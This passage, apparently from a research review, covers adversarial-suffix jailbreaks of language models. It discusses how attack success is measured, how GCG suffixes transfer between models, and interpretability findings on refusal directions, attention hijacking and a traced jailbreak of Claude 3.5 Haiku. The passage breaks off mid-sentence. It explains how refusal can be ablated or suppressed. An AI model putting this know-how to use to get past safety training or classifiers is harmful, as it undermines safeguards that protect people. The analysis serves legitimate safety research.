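The negative correlation for string matching is a more serious problem than its average error, because it means string matching tended to rank less harmful methods higher. If it had overstated every method equally, the ranking would still have been correct. Subtracting the average error of 0.484 from a GCG success rate wouldn't correct that rate, because the error varies from method to method and the 17 methods came largely from social media and earlier papers.

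The StrongREJECT rubric, which Souly and colleagues designed, asks a language model whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer with a rating of 0.25 on both scales gets 0.25, whereas string matching would count it as a complete success. HarmBench's classifier, which another group built, came about as close to the human ratings on average, so the good agreement doesn't depend on one team's rubric.

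String matching overstates success partly because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its safety training. Dolphin answered harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so a lower score had to come from a less useful answer. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

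Meade and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens per response, which is often too few to contain the information requested. Stopping there can also cut off a refusal that comes after the agreeable opening GCG optimizes for. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that Llama-Guard also doesn't check whether a harmful response is relevant or helpful, so even their lower rates may overstate what an attacker would gain.

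### Requests, samples and suffixes

The measured transfer rate depends on which requests are tested. Many studies use AdvBench, a collection built by Zou and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, 24 of its 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a suffix that happens to work on that subject can score many successes. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset for this reason. The rate also includes requests that the model would have complied with anyway. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without a suffix and 34.5% with the better Vicuna suffix, a gain of 26.5 percentage points.

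A suffix can also fail because of how the request is worded. One of the 2023 paper's authors took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. So a failure on one phrasing is limited evidence that a model will refuse the same request worded differently.

Several attempts at the same prompt raise the rate too. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time. They let PaLM-2 vary its answers, having found that this produced more harmful ones, and counted a success if any of eight answers was harmful. If every request has the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight is

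$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

The 36.1% in the table would then correspond to a success rate of about 5.4% per answer. But requests presumably differ, and if some always succeeded and the rest always failed, eight attempts would give the same result as one. The average rate per answer could therefore be anywhere from 5.4% to 36.1%, so the PaLM-2 column isn't comparable with the others.

Taking the best of several suffixes has a similar effect. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 34.5% of requests under the better of two suffixes and 46.9% when success with any of four counted, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged over three. An attacker who can try several suffixes cares about the best result for each request, but the average is needed to judge whether these suffixes transfer in general. Souly and colleagues found a large gap on GPT-4o, where the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 and taking the best of all 37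 for each request raised the score to 0.95.

Whichever judge is used, results on commercial systems are hard to interpret because a company may screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, add hidden instructions or retrain the model against known attacks, often without announcing it. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this reason. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so the developers had time to respond. The lower transfer to GPT-4 in 2024 could be due to a change to the model or its filters, a stricter judge or less effective suffixes.

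### Newer models

In 2024, Souly and colleagues tested two versions of GCG with 313 requests and the StrongREJECT rubric. Both worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but neither was effective on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. Three research groups have found transfer to GPT-3.5, the most consistent evidence for any commercial model. GPT-3.5 may be an unusually easy case because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT outputs.

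Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against these suffixes. If that training covered only known suffixes or close variants, a fresh search on a more recent open model might still find some that transfer, but not if the newer models resist suffixes in general. The 2024 results are consistent with both possibilities. The newer models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, as GPT-4o's score of 0.95 shows. The most effective methods used one language model to write readable prompts for attacking another.

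Effects other than lost refusals can also transfer. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used two small open models to find suffixes that made those models reason three to nine times longer. They reported that the suffixes also increased computation in o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ.

None of these studies includes a model released in 2026. The results for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-7B-Chat differ so widely that neither helps much in estimating the rate for current models. Researchers could get a useful current figure by finding suffixes on recent open models, testing each request with and without a suffix, and using a judge that reads the whole answer. For a commercial system, they would also need to run the tests with the filters switched off, which usually only the developer can do. Otherwise, a low rate could mean either that the model itself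 resists the suffix or that a filter stops it.

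## The refusal direction and how suffixes push against it

Suffixes found by the same search on the same model can differ greatly in how many other prompts they work on. To find out why, researchers measure how each suffix changes the model's activations, usually relative to the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

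### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they computed

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{l}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{l}(t),$$

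where $x_i^{l}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$. This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They tried each candidate on a small validation set and kept the one that best prevented refusals when they removed it and best caused refusals when they added it, without changing much else. The direction they kept is therefore one they had picked for its control over refusal. Whether that control extended to new instructions was still an open question, and the main experiments tested it.

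To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation its component along $\hat r$, the vector $r$ rescaled to length one:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

If $\hat r$ is $(1,0)$, for instance, an activation at $(3,1)$ moves to $(0,1)$. They removed the component at every layer and position so that later layers could not restore it. To add the direction, they added $r$ to the activations at every position in a single layer.

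Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rates and produced answers that a separate safety classifier judged harmful. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

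Removing the direction did little damage to the models' general abilities. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in the largest model of each of the five families. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects the models refuse to discuss.

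They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their results complicates the claim of necessity. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. For Qwen 7B, the figure was between 74% and 80% with or without a system prompt. Evidently, some other mechanism in the Llama-2 models could still prevent harmful answers.

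Arditi and colleagues also tested how one adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at the last token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Across 128 harmful instructions, the similarity was high, and it stayed high when they appended random tokens. When they appended the adversarial suffix instead, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

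### Three measurements of a suffix

Ball and colleagues (released 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compared 40,000 suffixes to study what separates those that transfer from those that don't, which one suffix on one model cannot show. They took activations at the token that ends the instruction, which comes after any suffix. Let $a^{\text{base}}$ be the activation without a suffix, $a^{\text{suffix}}$ the activation with one, and $v$ the refusal direction. They defined three quantities.

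Refusal connectivity measures how far the prompt alone extends along the direction:

$$s = \langle a^{\text{base}}, v\rangle.$$

Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces this:

$$\Delta = \langle a^{\text{base}}, v\rangle - \langle a^{\text{suffix}}, v\rangle.$$

Orthogonal shift is the size of the movement in all other directions. If $p(a)$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, then

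$$\delta = \big\lVert \big(a^{\text{suffix}} - p(a^{\text{suffix}})\big) - \big(a^{\text{base}} - p(a^{\text{base}})\big)\big\rVert_2.$$

Suppose $v$ is $(1,0)$ and a suffix moves a prompt's activation from $(3,1)$ to $(0.5,2)$. The prompt's refusal connectivity is 3. The push is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$, and the orthogonal shift is the distance between $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which is 1. A suffix that moved the activation to $(0.5,0)$ would have the same push and orthogonal shift, even though it moved the second coordinate the opposite way.

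The models were Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 100 harmful prompts, Ball and colleagues ran GCG with 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 prompts it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

Success was concentrated in certain prompts that were vulnerable to many suffixes and certain suffixes that worked on many prompts. Some suffixes failed on the prompt they were made for but succeeded on others. Ball and colleagues found that the three most successful suffixes for each model greatly reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

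### What predicts transfer

To measure these relationships, Ball and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the probability $P_{ij}$ that suffix $j$ jailbreaks prompt $i$:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2\Delta_{ij} + \beta_3\delta_{ij} + \text{interactions} + u_i + w_j.$$

The terms $u_i$ and $w_j$ account for prompts that are unusually easy to jailbreak and suffixes that are unusually effective. Without them, the regression would treat 99 tests of one suffix as 99 independent pieces of evidence. The interaction terms let the effect of one quantity depend on the level of another. Ball and colleagues expressed each of the three quantities in standard deviations because their scales differ.

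The table gives the coefficients from a regression on all three quantities together. The last two columns are for suffixes found on one model and tested on another. Marginal R² is the share of variation that the measured quantities account for, and conditional R² also counts the prompt and suffix terms. Coefficients marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
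|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Marginal R² | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Conditional R² | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

A larger push is associated with more success in all four models, and it is the strongest predictor in all but Vicuna, where refusal connectivity predicts success better. For a typical prompt and suffix on Qwen, with all three quantities at their averages, the fitted chance of success is about 3%, and raising the push by one standard deviation increases it to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change increases it from 0.14% to 0.41%. The three quantities also explain much less of the variation on Llama 3.2, where most of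 what the regression explains comes from unidentified differences between individual prompts and suffixes.

Similarity in topic between two prompts did little to predict whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. If a suffix were tailored to the topic of its original prompt, it should transfer best to prompts on similar topics. Ball and colleagues measured similarity between prompts in two ways, using the attacked model's own activations and a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Both measures were significantly related to transfer in every model, but with 990,000 observations even tiny effects are statistically significant. Similarity alone never accounted for more than 4.8% of the variation in transfer, and for Vicuna it accounted for almost none. The model's own activations always gave the stronger relationship, so two prompts can be more alike in those activations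 than their wording suggests.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. A suffix that overcomes stronger safety training may well transfer more widely. But Qwen was also the model most vulnerable to its own suffixes, so it might be vulnerable to suffixes from any model. One pair of models isn't enough to separate these explanations, but comparing suffixes from several source models on the same target would help. The regression can't explain transfer from Qwen to Llama because there were too few successes to reveal a pattern.

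### Whether push explains success

A suffix's push depends on where the activation starts and where it ends up. Write $e = \langle a^{\text{suffix}}, v\rangle$ for the end point, so that $e = s - \Delta$. Suppose that only the end point matters, and that the log-odds of a jailbreak fall by $c$ for each unit of $e$. Then

$$-c\,e = -c\,s + c\,\Delta,$$

and a regression on $s$ and $\Delta$ would find a negative coefficient for refusal connectivity and a positive one for push. Those are the signs in the table for all four models, although the connectivity coefficient for Llama 3.2 could be zero. In the earlier example, a push of 2.5 takes the prompt from 3 to 0.5. A prompt that started at 6 would end at 3.5 after the same push, still further along the refusal direction than the first prompt was without any suffix.

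This also suggests why refusal connectivity had no significant effect in three of the four models when Ball and colleagues tested it alone. If a strong suffix moves most prompts to a similar end point, the starting point makes little difference to the outcome. When the regression holds the push fixed, the starting point matters because it determines the end point.

The regression may therefore measure little more than the activation's position just before the answer begins. By then the model may have done most of the computation that determines whether it will refuse. A model about to comply should have a low projection onto the refusal direction whatever caused the compliance, so the correlation with success could be strong even if the direction only reflected the result of computation done elsewhere.

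Arditi and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against that last possibility, since removing the direction changed what the models did. Pushing against this direction is therefore likely part of how suffixes work, though it is a late step. The best suffixes push hardest against refusal, but that doesn't explain why one string of tokens pushes hard on many prompts, or on two different models.

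A more direct test would leave the suffix in place and restore only the component along the refusal direction to its value without the suffix. If the model went back to refusing, the push was necessary for the jailbreak. Ball and colleagues' interventions instead changed the text. They had Vicuna rephrase each prompt ten times and checked whether rephrasings with lower refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Vicuna's instructions also allowed it to put the request into a hypothetical scenario, which could make a jailbreak easier for other reasons. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2, they changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. The best of several settings raised the success rate only from 1.4% to 2.1%, and with the heaviest weighting on push, the suffixes succeeded less often than ordinary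 ones. If push were all that mattered, favouring it should have helped more.

Orthogonal shift is harder still to interpret. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, more shift went with more success in every model. In the joint regression, the coefficient is positive for Qwen and Llama 3.2 but negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. It isn't stable within a model either. Once the interactions are included, the effect of orthogonal shift on Qwen, for a prompt of average refusal connectivity, is

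$$0.29 - 0.91\,\Delta,$$

with $\Delta$ in standard deviations from its mean. The effect is positive for a suffix with an average push and becomes negative when the push is about a third of a standard deviation above average. On Llama 2 the corresponding expression is $-0.28 + 0.40\,\Delta$, which changes sign in the opposite direction. A likely reason is that orthogonal shift measures only distance. It combines every movement that isn't along $v$, and some of those movements may make refusal less likely while others make it more likely or have no effect.

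### Several refusal directions

Movement orthogonal to $v$ could affect refusal if a model has refusal directions other than $v$. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent rather than averaging activations, adjusting a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. A third term in the loss penalised any change that removing the vector caused in the model's responses to harmless requests.

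The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means, or better, and had fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4. So the difference of means isn't the only correct refusal direction, and some of it seems to have little to do with refusal.

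They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, they considered the cone

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\},$$

without the zero vector, and trained the $b_i$ so that every direction in the cone would control refusal. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to check. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though the worst directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

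Perpendicular directions might still be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the network's nonlinear components carry effects from one direction to another. They therefore set a stricter condition. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing $\mu$ doesn't change how strongly the activations align with $\lambda$ at any layer,

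$$\cos\big(x^{l}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{l}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{for all } l,$$

and the same holds with the two exchanged. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more jailbreaks, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means. Removing several differences of means taken from different layers gave no such improvement.

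To test whether actual text could affect these extra directions, Wollschläger and colleagues changed GCG's loss to also reward suppressing one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced the activations' alignment with that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. A suffix can therefore act on a refusal direction other than the usual one. Ball and colleagues' push would not detect this if the direction is perpendicular to $v$, and orthogonal shift would record it only as distance. Whether ordinary GCG suffixes do the same is unknown, since the suffixes here were explicitly optimized to do it.

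The number of separate mechanisms is also uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions to produce the same target responses, generated using the difference of means, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from being fully distinct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that break a content policy, exceed the model's abilities or are too vague to answer. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because all the categories share a core of features, while other features affect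 the style of the refusal. A model may therefore have many refusal directions that largely act through the same features.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts might represent harmfulness instead of refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two properties nearly coincide in the data. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". Some later work, including *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), compares prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. This comes closer to isolating refusal, but harmfulness and refusal still mostly overlap.

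Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They read activations in Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused.

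The template tokens contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

They then computed a difference of means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test couldn't distinguish them. To separate recognising harm from refusing, they added a question after each request about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. If steering makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, its answer should switch from "No" to "Certainly", but if steering only makes it more likely to refuse,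 the answer should stay "No".

On Qwen2, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results on the other models. These results are causal evidence for the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, which the clusters could only suggest. The refusal direction may work partly by making words of refusal more likely, without changing how the model classifies the request.

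For jailbreaks, they scored how harmful each request appeared to the model at the end of the instruction:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

where $h^{l}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and the $\mu^{l}$ are the average activations of the two groups. They computed a similar score for refusal at the end of the template. Adversarial suffixes generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Prompts that used persuasive language sometimes lowered both. A suffix can thus stop a model from refusing a request that its activations still mark as harmful, which makes it misleading to describe a large push as making the request look harmless.

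Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differed between types of risk, while refusal directions were similar across them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct refusal directions, but its categories included refusals unrelated to safety, and its safety-related directions were relatively close together. The two results are compatible if models refuse different dangerous requests in much the same way.

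### A jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

All of these experiments used open models, and most relied on directions that researchers had chosen in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic examined a jailbreak of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how features in a model contribute to a particular output token. The jailbreak was a readable prompt, written by hand, that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make a bomb. Haiku spelled out the word and began to give instructions, then refused after a sentence.

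The model did not refuse immediately after writing "bomb". At that word, two features associated with harmful requests or refusals were only about 30% and 10% as active as when someone asked for the same thing directly. The researchers suspected that the model had information about bombs and about a request for instructions, but had not combined them into a request to make a bomb. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making bombs at that word, setting it to ten times its later natural level. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%.

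Once the model had written an opening phrase about making a bomb, the features for bomb-making were about 80% as active as they were when the request was made directly. The chance of a refusal at that point was still only about 5%. The model tended to finish the sentence it had started, and features linked to the start of a new sentence seemed to help it switch to refusing.

This failure began earlier in the computation than the one Zhao and colleagues found with some suffixes. Haiku didn't initially recognise the request as harmful, whereas the suffixes suppressed refusal of requests that the models still represented as harmful. A low reading on a refusal direction could occur in either case. The account of Haiku is incomplete because the method doesn't explain how attention patterns form, and the researchers believe attention was important to both the initial failure and the eventual refusal.

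Refusals that look the same can also have different causes. In an informal follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) examined a similar prompt that gave the letters of "bomb" separately and failed as a jailbreak. They expected the refusal to come from the same features as the refusal of a direct request, but the attribution graph showed no features specific to making a bomb and little weight on the word "make". So they replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question. Haiku still refused, with a reply about creating explosives. The graph didn't show why, because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from parts of the computation that the method doesn't capture. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

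## How a suffix dominates the last tokens before the answer

A suffix has to act through attention to push activations at the closing template tokens away from the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced this route in Gemma 2 2B, a small open chat model from Google. They found that the suffixes that work on the most instructions tend to supply the largest share of what attention brings to the template tokens.

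The sample pairs each of 1,200 GCG suffixes with each of 741 harmful instructions, which makes 889,200 prompts. The suffixes came from only 300 searches, because the sample includes intermediate suffixes from each search. GCG changes one token at a time, so suffixes from the same search can share many tokens, and the sample holds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### Blocking and restoring the route

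To test whether jailbreaks depend on this route, Ben-Tov and colleagues took about 1,000 successful ones and used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. The jailbreaks then failed, even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because a suffix can affect the first token of the answer only through the template tokens' attention. If a researcher blocks that attention in every layer, a model that refuses without the suffix should refuse again. The test is more informative when the researcher supplies an agreeable opening, because the first tokens are then fixed. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran this version, and the template tokens' attention to the suffix still mattered. The suffix therefore seems to do more through the template tokens than select an opening.

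A test of sufficiency used 300 matched pairs of a failed and a successful jailbreak. Copying what the template tokens had received in the successful run into the failed run usually produced a jailbreak, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. The route through the template tokens is therefore mostly sufficient. Other influences may explain the exceptions, such as what the answer's own tokens receive directly from the suffix or the instruction.

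Separate evidence comes from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, who measured how much attention the last input token pays to the harmful request. Let $p$ be the total attention weight on the request's tokens in one attention head. They computed the ratio

$$\mathrm{ar} = \frac{p_{\text{with suffix}}}{p_{\text{without suffix}}}$$

for every head in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and about 0.3 at the end. Adding any text to a prompt tends to lower this ratio, because a head's attention weights sum to one and the new tokens take some of the total. That can explain the starting value of 0.8. It can't explain the later fall, since the suffix had the same length throughout the search.

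Hu and colleagues found that attention to the request also fell in two kinds of readable jailbreak, so the pattern is not specific to GCG. It is less clear whether this drop in attention causes the jailbreaks. They tried to reverse it by making the models' attention more concentrated, and attacks succeeded less often. This result would support their explanation only if attention concentrated on the request and triggered a refusal. By their own account, attention might instead concentrate on the attacker's added text, and the model might then not produce a harmful answer that is on topic.

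### The dominance score

An attention weight only partly measures a token's influence, because the length of the transformed vector it multiplies also matters. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

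Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured the contributions themselves. What attention adds to the template tokens in a layer is a sum over all the positions they attend to, so it can be split by where each part came from. Let $y$ be the total and $y_T$ the part that came from a segment $T$ of the prompt, such as the suffix. The dominance score of that segment is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle y_T, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

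This is the component of $y_T$ along the total $y$, as a fraction of $y$'s length. The scores of all segments sum to one, because the parts sum to $y$ and $\langle y,y\rangle = \lVert y\rVert^2$.

Suppose the total is $(2,1)$, so that $\lVert y\rVert^2 = 5$. Suppose also that the suffix contributes $(1.8, 0.6)$, the instruction $(0.1, 0.3)$ and the template tokens themselves $(0.1, 0.1)$. The scores are

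$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{3.6+0.6}{5} = 0.84, \quad D_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{0.2+0.3}{5} = 0.10, \quad D_{\text{template}} = \frac{0.2+0.1}{5} = 0.06.$$

The suffix supplies most of the total, while the request it accompanies supplies a tenth.

A score can also be negative or greater than one. If the instruction contributed $(-0.5, 0)$ and the suffix $(2.5, 1)$, with nothing from the template, the total would again be $(2,1)$, but the scores would be −0.2 and 1.2. The instruction's contribution would then have a component opposite to the total, which the suffix's contribution would more than offset.

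Ben-Tov and colleagues report in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* that, by this measure, GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens to an unusual degree. They call this hijacking because the tokens that should gather information about the whole prompt gather it mostly from the suffix.

### What dominance explains about universality

More dominant suffixes tended to work on more instructions. The correlation between a suffix's dominance and its universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and the highest correlation in a Qwen2.5 model was 0.62. Squaring these figures suggests that dominance accounts for roughly 30% and 38% of the variation in universality, so most of the variation has some other source.

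This relationship may explain why the same suffix can work on unrelated requests. If the template tokens receive most of their information from the suffix, changing the request changes little of what they receive. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that how similar two prompts are in topic hardly predicts whether a suffix will transfer from one to the other. The relationship is less useful for explaining transfer between models, because a different model transforms the same tokens with different weights.

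The score does not measure what the suffix contributes, which may account for much of the unexplained variation. If every vector in the worked example pointed the opposite way, with a total of $(-2,-1)$, all three scores would be unchanged. Two suffixes can therefore be equally dominant even if one makes refusal less likely and the other makes it more likely. Suffix push measures movement along the refusal direction but does not show which part of the prompt caused it. Researchers could put both quantities into one regression to test whether dominance still predicts success after controlling for push.

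*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 abstract, reports that suffix tokens are prone to becoming attention sinks. These are tokens that receive disproportionately high attention from the tokens after them, as punctuation and template tokens often do. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%. According to the abstract, the sinks add small changes along the refusal direction that build up over the layers and suppress refusal. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues saw one adversarial suffix suppress the direction when random suffixes of the same length did not. Any extra tokens take up some attention, but only particular tokens would both attract a lot of it and counteract refusal.

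Suffixes affect other concepts besides refusal at the last template token. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations there with and without a GCG suffix, using vectors that stand for named concepts. Across several models, the suffixes shifted activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets before the model began its answer. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a plausible way for a model to represent going along with a string of gibberish. The concepts also included gaming a preference model, which has no obvious connection to the requests. The labels are therefore better read as approximate, and a shift towards a concept doesn't show that the concept helped cause the jailbreak.

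Attention can only carry what is already present at the suffix's positions, and Ben-Tov and colleagues left open the role of the MLP layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, reports that in four safety classifiers from the BERT family, the adversarial signal first forms in early MLP layers at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries it to other positions. The same may happen in chat models, but unlike chat models, BERT-type classifiers let earlier tokens attend to later ones and produce a label instead of an answer.

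### Weakening the dominant contributions

If dominance helps cause jailbreaks, reducing it should make them fail more often. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this in three models by weakening the contributions that dominated the template tokens. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9%, 16% or 24%, depending on the model, while scores on tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points.

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose which attacks to include so that all three models would start at the same rate, 60%. That rate therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. The meaningful result is the relative drop, which ranges from about 2.5-fold to 6.5-fold. The paper's text puts the upper end at tenfold, but its results table doesn't support that.

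A correlation between dominance and universality doesn't show that dominance helps cause the jailbreaks, since something else could produce both. Reducing the dominant contributions made most of the attacks fail, so at least some of the suffix's effect passes through them. Crude damage to the model would also stop jailbreaks, by making it unable to answer anything well, but the intervention reduced usefulness only slightly. The surviving attacks could mean that the intervention left enough of the suffix's influence in place, or that those suffixes also work by another route.

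The intervention remains largely untested as a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the altered models only with suffixes found by searching on the original ones. GCG optimises a suffix for the exact model it searches on, so almost any alteration may make the suffix fail. An adaptive attack on the altered model might find suffixes that work without dominating the template tokens. The study's measurements also cover only GCG, so they don't show whether attacks that use readable text depend on the same mechanism.

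### Why the first answer tokens matter so much

A change at the template tokens can decide the whole answer because safety training has its largest effect at the positions that come right after them. Qi and colleagues measured this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. They took the same 330 harmful instructions they had used to measure refusals, and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$, they gave the base model and the safety-trained model the first $k-1$ tokens and computed

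$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest in much the same way as the base model.

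They illustrate the problem by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

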